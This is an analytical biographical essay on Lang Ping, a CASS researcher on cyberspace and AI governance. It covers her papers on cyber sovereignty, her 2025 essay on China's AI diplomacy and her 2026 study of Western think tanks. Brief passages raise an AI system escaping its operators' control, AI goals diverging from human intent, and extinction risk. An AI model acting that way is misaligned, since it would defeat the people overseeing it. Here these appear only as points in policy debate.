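# Lang Ping (郎平): a Chinese scholar of cyberspace and AI governance

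## Education, posts and early research

Lang Ping (郎平) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who writes on internet governance, cybersecurity and, more recently, the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She is a senior fellow and head of the national security division at the Institute of World Economics and Politics (IWEP) in Beijing, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS). She is not the volleyball champion and coach Lang Ping, whose name has the same two characters.

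There is little firm detail about her career, and most of it comes from half a page in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Global Governance in a Globalized World* (2021), a bilingual brochure for a forum that the academy held on 23 September that year. The half-page gives a degree, a rank, a post, one stay abroad and a list of papers. It prints her name in characters next to the institute's, so she can't be confused with the coach or anyone else called Lang Ping.

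### CASS and IWEP

CASS is a state research academy that works through institutes, and IWEP is its institute for the world economy and international politics. IWEP has small research divisions (研究室), each covering one field. In 2021 these included international finance, global governance and national security. IWEP also shares staff with the National Institute for Global Strategy, a CASS think tank. IWEP's director was the think tank's chief expert, and one of his deputies was its secretary-general.

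The academy's leaders have close ties to the Communist Party and the government. Gao Peiyong, a vice president in 2021, sat on the academy's Party group, the committee through which the Party directs the academy. He had also lectured three times at the study sessions that China's top leaders hold together.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' forum brochure describes the ties that IWEP's managers had to government ministries. Zhang Yuyan, the director, sat on advisory committees of the foreign and commerce ministries and coordinated a group of experts on international finance for the finance ministry. Zou Zhibo, a deputy director, had a background in missile and nuclear work. He had been deputy director of a defence ministry institute for nuclear strategy and arms control, a United Nations weapons inspector for Iraq, and disarmament counsellor at China's mission in Geneva. Another deputy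 director, Zhang Bin, had led more than twenty commissioned projects for clients including the central bank and the ministries of finance, commerce and industry. Officials therefore move into the institute, and its economists do commissioned work for the government, but these managers' careers are poor evidence of how much any one researcher's paper influences a ministry.

A division head's work beyond writing papers is easier to see in the records of Lang's colleagues than in Lang's own. The University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has a staff page for the head of the great-power relations division at another CASS institute, the one for Asia-Pacific and global strategy. The page lists projects for the Party's central foreign affairs office, the National Security Commission, the Party's International Department, and the foreign and commerce ministries. It also lists more than ten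 academy prizes for reports submitted to officials. According to the page, central leaders had put a 批示, a written remark or instruction, on this scholar's work, which for a policy researcher is proof that a senior leader read it.

The job can also include teaching. The head of IWEP's global governance division teaches graduate courses on global governance and on international cooperation and development for the academy's university and the commerce ministry, according to the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network in Berlin.

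Lang's note in the CASS brochure lists no commissioned projects, teaching, or editorial or advisory seats, though she may well have some. Other notes near hers do include such work. Li Dongyan, an IWEP specialist on the United Nations, is listed as a doctoral supervisor and a council member of the United Nations Association of China. Gao Haihong, who works on international finance, is listed as co-chair of a task force in the T20, the group of think tanks that provides ideas to the G20. The participants probably supplied their own notes, which vary considerably in length and content, so the omissions are only weak evidence that Lang has no such roles.

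Her division looks small. Two of its assistant research fellows, Zeng Chenyu and Zhang Yuan, were on the forum's staff list, alongside several people from the global governance division. It is unclear how many others her division had in 2021.

### How the ranks work

Researchers at Chinese academies advance through ranks that parallel those in universities. The English titles are confusing because in 2021 CASS used "Senior Fellow" for the top rank and "Senior Research Fellow", which sounds higher, for the one below it.

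| Chinese rank | CASS's English in 2021 | Rough university equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 研究员 | Senior Fellow | Full professor |
| 副研究员 | Senior Research Fellow | Associate professor |
| 助理研究员 | Assistant Research Fellow | Lecturer or assistant professor |

Research rank and administrative office are separate. Ren Lin headed IWEP's global governance division in 2021 while still an associate research fellow (副研究员), and Li Dongyan held the top rank but no office. A 2018 curriculum vitae from the Development Research Center of the State Council, a government think tank, shows one researcher being promoted in both. The researcher joined in July 2005, the same month they finished a doctorate in engineering. Over the next ten years they became an assistant and then an associate research fellow, and the deputy director and then director of a research office. From May 2015 they were a full research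 fellow and deputy head of a department.

Even a firm date for Lang's promotion to senior fellow would not show when she took over the division, since she could have headed it for years at the lower rank or reached the top rank long before becoming its head.

### The doctorate and the year at Georgetown

Lang holds a 法学博士, literally a doctorate in law. The English half of her note has only "Ph.D."

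The "law" in 法学博士 (doctor of law) is an official degree category that includes political science and international relations as well as legal studies. The CASS brochure, for example, lists a 法学博士 from the University of Bristol for Xu Jian, then president of China Foreign Affairs University, and a few lines further down gives the same degree as a "Ph.D. in International Relations". The division head on the staff page of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also has a 法学博士, with international relations as the named specialism.

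Lang therefore need not have trained as a lawyer, and probably did not, since her note describes her subject as the governance of cyberspace from the perspective of international relations. But a Chinese jurist would have the same title, and the note doesn't give the university or the year, either of which might settle the question. It also doesn't give the date she joined IWEP.

The earliest dated event in her career is a stay at Georgetown University in Washington, from February 2013 to January 2014. She is described in the Chinese text as a visiting scholar at the university's Asian studies centre and in the English text as a visiting researcher at its Asian Studies Program, which are surely the same place. Visiting scholars usually keep a post at home and do their own research during the year. If Lang's visit followed that pattern, she already had a job in China by early 2013, quite possibly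 at IWEP. The note lists no project for the year. The host was a regional studies programme with no special connection to technology, so it is unclear whether she went there to work on the internet or took up the subject during the visit.

### Senior fellow and head of the division

The next record of Lang's position is a commentary she wrote for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, after the December 2015 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China. The byline of *China's internet diplomacy after the Wuzhen summit* gives her title as "a Senior Research Fellow" at IWEP.

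By the table above, the English title in her byline would make her a 副研究员 at the time and put her promotion to the top rank between the end of 2015 and September 2021. This is only a reasonable guess, because the byline gives no Chinese title to check against, an editor in India had no reason to follow a CASS convention, and a Chinese scholar writing in English might use the phrase for either rank. The byline also lists no headship. She might have mentioned one if she had held it, but short bylines often omit such posts.

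By September 2021, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences listed her as 研究员 (senior fellow) and 国家安全研究室主任 (head of the national security division).

The forum marked fifty years since the People's Republic took China's seat at the United Nations. It was held at IWEP and ran for two hours in the evening, Beijing time, with a video link for the foreign guests. Lang and Gao Haihong were the two commentators in the second session, on the order of global governance in a changing world, and had five minutes each. They responded to Ferdinando Nelli Feroci, a former Italian ambassador to the European Union; Chen Dongxiao, who runs the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies; the French economist Jean Pisani-Ferry; and Xu Jian. The guest list included reporters from Xinhua, the *People's Daily* and *China Daily*.

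Her part in this fairly prominent event was modest. IWEP used its own senior people to comment on outside speakers in both sessions, so the invitation is evidence of her standing inside the institute more than of a reputation beyond it. The session's subject was also wider than the internet, which suggests that the institute thought she could speak about global governance in general.

Two later titles do not quite match the one from 2021.

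The first comes from the Brazilian journal *Princípios*, which published Lang's essay on China's part in AI governance, *Progressos, desafios e papel da China na governança global da inteligência artificial*, in 2025. A closing note calls Lang a "pesquisador associado", an associate researcher, at IWEP. This is much more likely to be a translator's choice than a demotion. The essay first appeared in English in a Chinese magazine, and Cristhiano Duarte, a member of the Brazilian journal's editorial board, translated it into Portuguese. The rank therefore passed from Chinese through English into Portuguese, which has no fixed equivalent for "research fellow". The Portuguese noun is also masculine, whereas CASS's English note refers to "her research interests", so whoever wrote the Brazilian note may have known little about Lang. The Chinese title that CASS itself gives her is much better evidence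 of her rank.

The second dates from 2026, when an English-language publication described her as a senior fellow and director of IWEP's "Security Studies Division". That year, a paper she wrote with Zhang Mengxi on Western think tanks' research into AI governance appeared in the first issue of a series from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai.

The Security Studies Division and the national security division are almost certainly the same group of people, and the only real doubt is whether the office changed its name. Loose translation would easily explain the difference. The CASS brochure alone has three English names for 国家安全研究室 within thirty pages: "National Security Division", "Division of National Security" and "Department of National Security". The English half of Lang's note is also careless, listing one paper twice and omitting three that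 the Chinese half includes. 研究室, the ordinary word for a division, literally means "research office", so a translator who rendered 研究 as "studies" and dropped the word for "national" would get "Security Studies Division" from the same Chinese name.

Lang ran a security division at IWEP in both 2021 and 2026, and nothing suggests a break in between. Its English name changed, and the simpler explanation is a new translation of the same Chinese name. But the division may also have been renamed from 国家安全研究室 to 安全研究室, and only a Chinese title from 2026 could settle this.

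The date she first became head is unclear. The 2015 byline does not mention the post, which may mean she took it up within the following six years.

### Before 2013

There is very little information about the years before Georgetown. Lang's note credits her with several dozen academic papers and names ten of them in Chinese as representative works, without dates. All ten are about the internet or cyberspace, so they don't indicate an earlier field. The note does not give the subject of her doctoral thesis.

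She may still have worked in another field earlier. A list of representative works is selective, and scholars who change subject often leave out their earlier work, particularly in a note for a conference that invited them because of the new subject. Her post as head of a national security division is slight evidence of an earlier field, since such a division covers much more than computer networks and its head might be expected to have worked on other things. But by 2021 states and scholars treated cybersecurity as a central part of national security, so a specialist in it would also have been a natural choice for the post.

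## The move to internet governance and the cyberspace papers

It is unclear why Lang began studying the internet. In her CASS note she lists her fields as global internet governance, cybersecurity and cyber diplomacy, but does not say how or when she became interested in them.

Lang was working on internet governance within a year of leaving Georgetown. *Global Review* (国际展望), a Shanghai journal, published her article on cooperation and rivalry in making rules for cyberspace in its sixth issue of 2014. Another of her articles, whose title calls cybersecurity a new item on the global agenda, is probably older, since the phrase would have sounded dated by the middle of the decade. If so, she may have been writing about the internet before she went to Washington, and that interest may have led to the visit.

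Her year there was eventful for the field. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet and telephone data the agency was collecting, and other governments began to question America's privileged place in running the internet. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its oversight of the internet's central address system, which it did in October 2016. China was promoting cyber sovereignty during the same years, and in November 2014 it held the first World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. These events gave a Chinese scholar of international relations plenty of reasons to turn to the subject, even without a year in Washington.

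### The ten papers

These are the ten papers in Lang's note:

| Chinese title | English |
|---|---|
| 互联网如何改变国际关系 | How the internet changes international relations |
| 主权原则在网络空间面临的挑战 | Challenges to the principle of sovereignty in cyberspace |
| 中国参与网络空间国际治理的国家利益分析 | China's national interests in the international governance of cyberspace |
| 网络空间国际秩序的形成机制 | How international order forms in cyberspace |
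| 全球网络空间规则制定的合作与博弈 | Cooperation and rivalry in making global rules for cyberspace |
| 国际互联网治理：挑战与应对 | International internet governance: challenges and responses |
| 网络空间安全：一项新的全球议程 | Cyberspace security: a new item on the global agenda |
| 网络恐怖主义的界定、解读与应对 | Cyberterrorism: definition, interpretation and responses |
| 从全球治理视角解读互联网治理“多利益相关方”框架 | The multi-stakeholder framework for internet governance, from the perspective of global governance |
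| 网络空间国际机制比较与应对 | International cyberspace institutions: comparison and responses |

The titles are mostly about rules, institutions, and what states want from them. None suggests a technical study of networks or an account of how China governs the internet at home. This focus fits Lang's move into the subject from international relations.

Three of the titles end in 应对 ("responses"), and the English half of the note has "China's Response" for one of them, the paper on internet governance. This wording and the paper on China's national interests suggest that Lang was writing at least partly for Chinese policymakers.

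The three papers missing from the English half are on sovereignty, China's national interests and rivalry over rules. A foreign guest would probably have found these three the most contentious, so they may have been left out to be tactful, but carelessness is at least as good an explanation.

### Who should run the internet

Two of the ten papers, on the multi-stakeholder framework and on international institutions, deal with the oldest argument in the field. Computers can find each other online only if everyone uses the same system of names and numbers, so somebody has to coordinate it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, does this. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments take part in its policy-making, but governments have an advisory committee rather than a vote on its board.

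This is multi-stakeholder governance. Charles Mok's *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (2026) describes it as resting on a "community of equals" with open, global, bottom-up procedures. Mok wrote the paper around a panel at an ICANN forum in Taipei that May. The forum was still debating the question in his title almost ten years after the US government gave up its oversight, which suggests that the handover did not end the argument.

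Under the multilateral alternative, states make the rules, usually through the United Nations, where each has one vote. Its supporters argue that participants in the multistakeholder process are not really equals, because most of the companies and experts who can afford to attend come from rich countries. Opponents usually reply that many governments would use a bigger say to control what their citizens read.

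*Governing Cyberspace*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, identifies China and Russia as the main supporters of cyber sovereignty and most liberal democracies as supporters of the multi-stakeholder model. It describes this divide as one of the most prominent ideological conflicts over cyberspace.

This is a fair account of what governments say they want, but a less reliable guide to what Chinese companies and officials do inside the existing bodies. In *Rising China and the Global Internet*, Riccardo Nanni, a political scientist at the University of Bologna, examines how Chinese state and non-state actors take part in setting standards for the mobile internet. He argues that they have gained influence within existing institutions without necessarily changing their norms. A country can campaign at the United Nations for a bigger role for states while its firms do well in the forums that engineers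 and companies run.

Lang's clearest public comment on China's campaign is a commentary for the Observer Research Foundation on the second Wuzhen conference, in December 2015. More than 2,000 people from over 120 countries and regions attended. Xi Jinping gave the opening speech for the first time, proposing four principles and five initiatives that, in Lang's account, would make the internet "safer, interconnected and constructive". The first principle was respect for cyber sovereignty.

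Lang credited the conference with two major achievements and listed a new high-level advisory committee first. Her account is sympathetic and diplomatic, written for readers in a country whose support China wanted. Her emphasis on a new institution is typical of her interests.

Hu Yong (2016), a professor of journalism at Peking University, took a much less friendly view of the Wuzhen project in an essay that Hong Kong's public broadcaster published in January 2016. Hu recalled that at the end of the first conference the organisers had tried and failed to get the delegates to agree to a "Wuzhen declaration" endorsing respect for each country's cyber sovereignty. Lu Wei, then China's chief internet regulator, said afterwards that one or two conferences could not produce a consensus.

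Beyond criticising the organisers' clumsiness, Hu argued that governments have no right to settle the internet's future alone, because it gives individuals the power to speak, create, learn and share, and no single government or institution controls it. In Hu's view, the billions of people who use it should have the largest say. Hu compared the moment to 1215, when the English barons made King John accept Magna Carta, and called on users to organise against the power of both governments and companies. Hu also argued that China's economic weight would not bring it real influence unless its people could imagine and communicate freely.

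This is a strong case against letting states decide alone, and it is striking that it came from inside a leading Chinese university. The essay is weaker on the alternative. Hu wants governments to step back and give civil society and companies a larger part, but companies are one of the two powers that users are supposed to restrain. The essay also offers no way for billions of users to have a say, and in practice "users" often means whichever organisations claim to speak for them.

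### Cyber sovereignty

Lang has contributed directly to China's case for cyber sovereignty. In September 2021 a group of Chinese universities and think tanks issued the third version of a position paper, Wuhan University's *网络主权* (Cyber Sovereignty, 2021). Its list of ten experts includes 郎平, a senior fellow at CASS. The list omits IWEP, but the name, rank, academy and subject match Lang's, and the CASS think tank linked to IWEP was one of the eight sponsors.

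Huang Zhixiong of Wuhan University convened the group. Several of its members were lawyers, and two worked outside mainland China: Nicholas Tsagourias at the University of Sheffield and Zhao Yun at the University of Hong Kong.

The argument begins with farming societies, where people lived and worked mainly on land and sovereignty was chiefly about defending territory. With industry, human activity expanded to the sea and the air, and sovereignty expanded with it. On this account, so much of life now takes place online that cyberspace has become a new domain of the state, and sovereignty extends there too.

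The experts then argue that the United Nations Charter's principle of sovereign equality covers every field in which states deal with each other, including cyberspace. They add that, in practice, every state already applies its sovereignty online, although states disagree about what this allows them to do.

The second version, Wuhan University's *网络主权* (2020), has a formal definition. Cyber sovereignty is the "natural extension" of state sovereignty into cyberspace. It gives a state supreme authority at home, and independence from outsiders, over the network facilities, users and online conduct within its territory, and over the related data and information. Several rights follow from this:

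- **Independence:** a state may choose its own path of internet development, its own model of governance and its own policies, without outside interference.
- **Equality:** states take part as equals in international governance and make the international rules together.
- **Jurisdiction:** a state may pass laws and regulate to protect national security, the public interest and the rights of its citizens and organisations.

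Much of this is widely accepted. In 2013 a United Nations group of government experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed that state sovereignty applies to states' conduct online and to their jurisdiction over infrastructure on their territory. Few people deny that a country may prosecute a hacker living within its borders or regulate a data centre there.

Including "information" in the definition is a problem because a right over what people read and write is quite different from a right over cables and servers. The historical argument doesn't help here, because the spread of sovereignty from land to sea and air was about who controls a place. Even for places, it proves too little, since most of the ocean lies outside any state's territory. One could accept the whole history and conclude that part of cyberspace should be like the high seas.

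Equality poses a different problem. If states make the rules together, companies and civil society are at best consulted, which is what Hu Yong objected to. The experts respond mostly with procedure, saying that governments should consult as equals and look for common ground while accepting their differences. That may calm a dispute between two governments, but it doesn't help a user whose complaint is against their own government.

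Critics also warn that if every state runs its own part of the internet, the network will break into national pieces. Huang Ying (2022), a researcher at another CASS institute, gives a different cause in *新兴技术视域下的网络空间“碎片化”探究*, an article on new technology and the "fragmentation" of cyberspace. Huang argues that technologies such as AI, 5G and blockchain connect people but also speed up fragmentation, because they fit badly with existing infrastructure, spread resources unevenly and outpace the institutions that govern them. States then fight over ideas, issues and models of governance. Huang sees this process as a threat to sovereignty and proposes a "multilateral, democratic and transparent" system of governance as the remedy.

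Huang is surely right that national regulation is not the only cause. But a government that blocks foreign websites is also deliberately dividing the network.

It is hard to say how much of the 2021 paper is Lang's. Its opening paragraphs match the 2020 version word for word, apart from an added sentence about the pandemic, and CASS had already put its name to that version. Lang therefore joined, or at least publicly lent her name to, a project whose main argument was already in place. Her listing is good evidence that she was willing to endorse the doctrine and that its sponsors thought her worth including, but it does little to show that she devised any part of it.

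Her own paper on the subject has a more guarded title, which presents sovereignty as a principle that faces "challenges" in cyberspace. She could still fully support the doctrine, since one can study the obstacles to a principle in order to defend it. The project's fourth version, Wuhan University's *网络主权* (2023), later added a similar part on the main challenges to cyber sovereignty, along with accounts of national practice by experts from several countries. By then the project had eleven sponsors, again including the CASS think tank.

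### Companies as makers of norms

Lang returned to the question of how order forms in cyberspace in an article with Yang Le of Tsinghua University's journalism school. *科技企业与网络空间国际秩序构建* (Technology companies and the building of international order in cyberspace) examines how far companies can shape that order, and by what means (Yang and Lang, 2024). It appeared in that year's fourth issue of *International Economic Review* (国际经济评论).

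According to their abstract, cyberspace still has few binding international rules, so norms are an effective way to build order. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, and it can work without a treaty or a court if enough of the important players accept it. Companies have technology and data that governments lack, which makes them plausible sponsors of such norms.

Yang and Lang compare the efforts of Microsoft, Siemens and Huawei to promote cybersecurity norms. They chose the three for their different home countries, methods and results.

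They found that the leading companies have developed fairly mature ways of promoting norms but have trouble getting the rest of their industry to follow. Norms that companies are supposed to carry out do better than norms for governments. Company proposals can get into state-led negotiations, but competition between states over digital technology, and geopolitics more generally, easily disrupt them.

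Two well-known examples fit the second finding. In 2017 Microsoft called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", under which governments would promise not to attack civilian technology in peacetime, but no such treaty has followed. The next year Siemens and several other large firms launched a Charter of Trust, a set of security commitments they could start applying to their own products and suppliers immediately. Companies can write security requirements into supplier contracts, but they have no comparable power over armies or intelligence services.

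Huawei illustrates the geopolitical limit. After the United States imposed trade restrictions on the company in 2019, US officials were likely to be suspicious of any Huawei proposal on network security, whatever its merits.

Three cases are a small sample, and the companies differ in more than their methods. Microsoft is American, Siemens German and Huawei Chinese, and they sell different things. If one did better than another, it would be hard to tell whether its method or its nationality was the reason. All three are also huge, so the findings may not apply to smaller firms.

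The article still makes it hard to describe Lang as simply a supporter of rule by states. She and Yang argue that companies can start norms and sometimes carry them into diplomacy, which is close to the view of those who defend the multi-stakeholder model. But they also find that companies have the least success with norms that governments must follow, and that rivalry between states can undo that success. A reader could accept these findings and either want companies to have a larger formal role or conclude that only an agreement between governments will hold.

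## Writing on AI governance

### From cyberspace to AI

Lang's earliest known piece on AI is a short interview from May 2024, though she may well have written about it earlier. The interview is one of five commentaries in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance, 2024), a China Social Sciences Network collection. The interview's byline gives her the same post and rank as in 2021. All five commentaries are about the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The initiative's eleven proposals include keeping AI under human control, respecting the sovereignty and laws of countries that receive AI products, and discussing a new AI body within the United Nations.

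Much of the interview applies Lang's view of cyberspace to AI. She says each country's AI policy falls under its own sovereignty, even if governments often have to consider how others will react. Global governance then has to combine these national policies into a common standard. She doesn't explain how, and this is the hard part, because governments that are free to choose their own rules will often choose incompatible ones.

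Lang thinks the initiative's main purpose is to prevent risk, and she suggests sorting risks by motive, perception and severity. Engineers can prevent unintended harm by technical means, but those means won't stop deliberate misuse. Perception matters because the same danger looks worse to a country with weak defences. Severity depends on whether a danger threatens a country's overall interests, its major interests or only ordinary ones. She advises building up "security capability" (安全能力), since a country with enough of it can embrace risk instead of fearing it.

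Lang draws too sharp a line between accidents and misuse, a standard distinction in writing on AI safety. Technical safeguards stop some misuse, for example when a model refuses to help someone build a weapon. And if an AI system escaped its operators' control, that might be neither a deliberate attack nor an accident that engineers knew how to prevent. Her advice on capability also suits some dangers better than others. A country can harden its own networks against hackers but has much less protection against a pathogen released abroad.

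In the same collection, Li Yan, who runs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, reads the initiative differently. Li treats AI governance as a balance between security and development, and worries that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The initiative gives development and security equal weight, so Lang's emphasis on risk is partly her own, which is unsurprising because she heads a security division.

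IWEP and Wuhan University, two of the institutions behind China's cyber sovereignty papers, were also among the fifteen that launched the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024) at that year's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The report's first principle is respect for national sovereignty, including each country's right to choose its own model of technological development. This right is close to the "independence" that the earlier papers claimed for states online. The report calls the United Nations the main channel for global AI governance. It names no individual authors, so there is no basis for crediting Lang with any of it.

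### The 2025 essay

Lang's fullest statement on AI is the 2025 essay that *Princípios* translated from *Contemporary World*, a magazine of the Communist Party's International Department, which manages the Party's foreign relations. Lang doesn't seem to comment on AI in the news often, so this essay and a 2026 study with Zhang Mengxi are the best sources for her recent views.

The essay opens with a chronicle of international efforts to govern AI, led by the United Nations. Lang starts around 2010, when UN agencies began to assess AI's effects on education, culture and telecommunications, and continues to the March 2025 drafts for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The chronicle also includes the G7, the G20, the BRICS group and the safety summits.

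Lang says little about companies as makers of rules, which is odd for someone who had published a paper on that subject a year earlier. For example, sixteen companies signed safety commitments around the Seoul summit in May 2024, but Lang covers only the governments' declarations.

She then gives three reasons why governments find it hard to agree on global rules.

The first is that the technology and its regulation are unsettled. Lang argues that AI is at an early stage and that governments keep revising their rules because they want its economic benefits. Her main evidence comes from the Paris summit of February 2025. The European Union had passed a comprehensive AI law only the year before, but one of its commissioners, Henna Virkkunen, announced in Paris that it had begun to relax its rules. The US vice president, J. D. Vance, warned at the summit that too much regulation could destroy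 a new industry.

Lang also writes that AI is not yet widely applied. This was already doubtful in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people used chatbots every week, although it was more accurate for factories and hospitals. Her point about regulation is stronger, because a government will rarely sign a treaty that is much tougher than its own law, even though it can in principle regulate lightly at home and still accept a few strict international limits.

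Rivalry between the great powers is the second obstacle. Lang cites Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that Donald Trump announced in January 2025, and InvestAI, the European programme that followed it. She also describes the alarm in Western countries when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model. She expects that as more powers join the race, their disagreements will make a single set of global rules harder to reach.

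The essay gives a poor idea of who is competing in the AI race, even to a reader who accepts everything Lang says about the race itself. Her examples are nearly all American and European. China appears mainly as the country whose success alarmed others, although it has had a national plan since 2017 to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The essay also doesn't discuss China's military use of AI.

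The third obstacle is that governments put national security first. Lang accepts that future artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and act like a person, could give countries a strong reason to cooperate. But for now, governments are more concerned with disinformation, automated cyberattacks and new weapons. She calls the war in Ukraine a laboratory for AI, with uses in drones, intelligence, decision support and cyber operations.

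This leads to a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself frighten others into doing the same. Lang says policymakers should seek advantages without setting off this cycle, but she concedes that competitiveness and deterrence often come first. This is the most convincing of her three obstacles, because it explains why governments that share a fear of AI may still refuse to limit it. It is also a problem for the Wuzhen report, which leaves out military AI on the grounds that it belongs to a separate international process. Leaving it out makes agreement easier, but if Lang is right, military competition will weaken cooperation on civilian AI too.

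#### Is AI a bigger threat than nuclear weapons?

Lang argues that AI may pose a greater threat to national security than nuclear weapons, because it is easy to use and can spread quickly.

She bases the claim on how many people could cause harm and does not compare how much harm they could do. The claim is plausible if she means that attacks with AI are more likely, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while a great many people can use a capable AI model. On her evidence, it is much harder to defend as a claim about the worst case, because disinformation, cyberattacks and drones are all far less destructive than a nuclear war.

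The claim is also hard to reconcile with her 2024 interview, where she suggested that capable countries could embrace risk. The 2025 essay describes the United States as both the leading AI power and one of the countries most alarmed by a rival's progress. Lang might reply that being good at AI is different from being able to defend against it, but she doesn't make that argument.

#### China's role

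Lang's account of China's role in AI governance is entirely favourable. She describes China as a consistent participant and often a leader, and says other countries have widely praised its efforts. Her most substantial example is a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which China proposed and the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. China followed it that September with an action plan and a proposal for a "group of friends" to support the work. She also mentions a joint statement with France, a BRICS centre for AI cooperation with a base in Shanghai, and agreements with countries including Vietnam and Cambodia.

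Her summary of Xi's initiative leaves out the proposal on respecting other countries' sovereignty, which had been one of the main topics of her interview a year earlier. She may have been short of space, since she also leaves out the proposals on privacy, discrimination and ethics. But sovereignty is the most contentious part of China's position, and she may have left it out because the essay was for foreign readers.

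Lang writes that China took part in the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and signed the declarations of each, but the claim about signing in Seoul appears to be wrong. China signed at Bletchley in 2023 and in Paris in 2025. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Declaration, and China was not among them. China also did not join the longer statement that ministers issued the next day. The mistake might come from translation, since "signed declarations at the summits" could easily become "signed the declarations of each".

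#### What happens next

Lang thinks the future of global governance depends on how AI develops and on how the great powers get along. If technical progress stalls, she expects governments to concentrate on capacity building, on narrowing the gap between countries and on the risks of existing systems. If conflicts like those in Ukraine, the Middle East and South Asia get worse, she thinks collective action will be ineffective. But she also thinks countries can develop AI together if they treat each other respectfully and as equals.

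The essay offers little guidance on what governments should do if AI progress continues, and progress did not stall. Her later work with Zhang cites an April 2026 commentary on Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, according to which AI that can find and exploit software flaws by itself is arriving faster.

In July 2026, China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and others founded an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reported that several more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed the agreement on 31 July. Xi's initiative, as Lang summarised it, supported talks on an AI institution within the UN framework. The new organisation is separate from the UN, so it may add to the UN's work or compete with it.

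### The study of Western think tanks

In 2026 Lang shifted from studying government agreements to studying the recommendations of Western policy researchers. For *Research Trends of Artificial Intelligence Governance by Think Tanks in the West*, Lang and Zhang (2026) collected the AI publications of seven institutes from January 2023 to April 2026. They chose the start date because ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022.

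The seven institutes are the RAND Corporation, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Bruegel in Brussels, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the Brookings Institution, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which hosted Lang in 2013. Lang and Zhang chose them for their influence, links to policymakers, research capacity and regional spread. They searched the institutes' websites for reports, briefs, commentaries, interviews and records of meetings, then screened the results by hand, which left 911 items.

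The yearly totals rose from 150 in 2023 to 234 in 2024 and 391 in 2025, with another 136 in the first four months of 2026. Lang and Zhang conclude that output is still increasing, since the 2026 figure is 38.8% higher than the figure for the same months of 2025.

The increase seems less dramatic in their own numbers. That percentage implies about 98 items in the first four months of 2025, which leaves 293 for the other eight, or almost 37 a month. The rate in early 2026 was 34 a month. Output therefore jumped during 2025 and then levelled off, at least for now.

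Lang and Zhang read each item and assigned it to one of five themes:

| Theme | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social impact and domestic regulation | 269 | 29.5% |
| National strategy and great-power competition | 247 | 27.1% |
| Military applications and security risks | 179 | 19.6% |
| Industrial development and markets | 122 | 13.4% |
| International cooperation and global governance | 94 | 10.3% |

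The small share for international cooperation is perhaps the most useful result for a Chinese reader, because China focuses so much of its AI diplomacy there. But the categories overlap. A paper on export controls could be classified under rivalry, military power or industry, and one proposing safety talks with China could go under competition or cooperation. The article gives no rules for such cases and doesn't say whether two people coded the same items to check for agreement.

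The choice of institutes also affects the result, because the study mostly covers institutes in Washington and California. Six of the seven are American, and they produced 883 of the 911 items, or 97%. Bruegel produced the other 28. Lang and Zhang hoped that the European offices of RAND and Carnegie would add some balance, but the sample has no independent British, French or German institute.

CSIS and CSET strongly affect the results for the American group. Nearly two thirds of each institute's output falls under great-power competition or military matters, and together they account for about half of all items in those two themes. Without them, the themes' combined share would drop from 47% to about 37%. A different selection of American institutes could easily have shown less focus on security.

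The selection relied on a University of Pennsylvania ranking for 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Several organisations that specialise in AI policy have become prominent since. The ranking is still a reasonable way to find large, established institutes, but it is a poor guide to which ones now matter most on AI.

#### Catastrophic risk

Lang and Zhang briefly discuss catastrophic risk under international cooperation and present it as an open disagreement. They cite RAND researchers who warned that AI systems' goals could diverge from what people intend, a CSET warning about a "Hindenburg-style disaster", and a CSIS commentary that treated human extinction as a serious concern. But James Lewis of CSIS argued that constant talk of catastrophe could create false panic and bad policy. A RAND team led by Michael Vermeer examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens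 or climate change. The team could not rule out extinction, but thought each route would take a long time, which might let people respond.

RAND and CSIS appear on both sides, so neither institute can be said to have a single position on the question. Lang and Zhang do not say which side they find more persuasive.

They also report a dispute that bears on Lang's nuclear comparison. Vermeer had suggested that if advanced AI turned out to need vast resources and carry serious risks, governments could copy nuclear controls and set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Lauren Kahn of CSET and Michael Horowitz replied that the nuclear model would make governments too optimistic about stopping the spread of AI models. They preferred to learn from bodies that set standards, such as those for aviation and telecommunications. In 2025 Lang had said that AI might be more threatening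 than nuclear weapons because it spreads easily. If she was right about how easily it spreads, Kahn and Horowitz have the stronger argument.

#### Conclusions and advice to China

Lang and Zhang mainly conclude that Western think tanks have become more pragmatic. They see a shift from pursuing breakthroughs towards lasting strengths such as energy, computing power and talent. They think the think tanks now talk less about containing rivals and more about winning foreign markets for Western technology, while still restricting key exports. They also find that general debates about whether to regulate AI have given way to practical questions about indicators, rules and institutions.

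These changes may well be real, but the study can't establish them, because it counts publications by year and by theme without showing how the themes changed from year to year. The case for a shift rests on examples that Lang and Zhang picked from a very large pool. They also set out to explore how think tanks influence Western policy, but they mostly show that researchers take government jobs, testify to legislatures and accept official commissions, which is evidence of access more than of influence.

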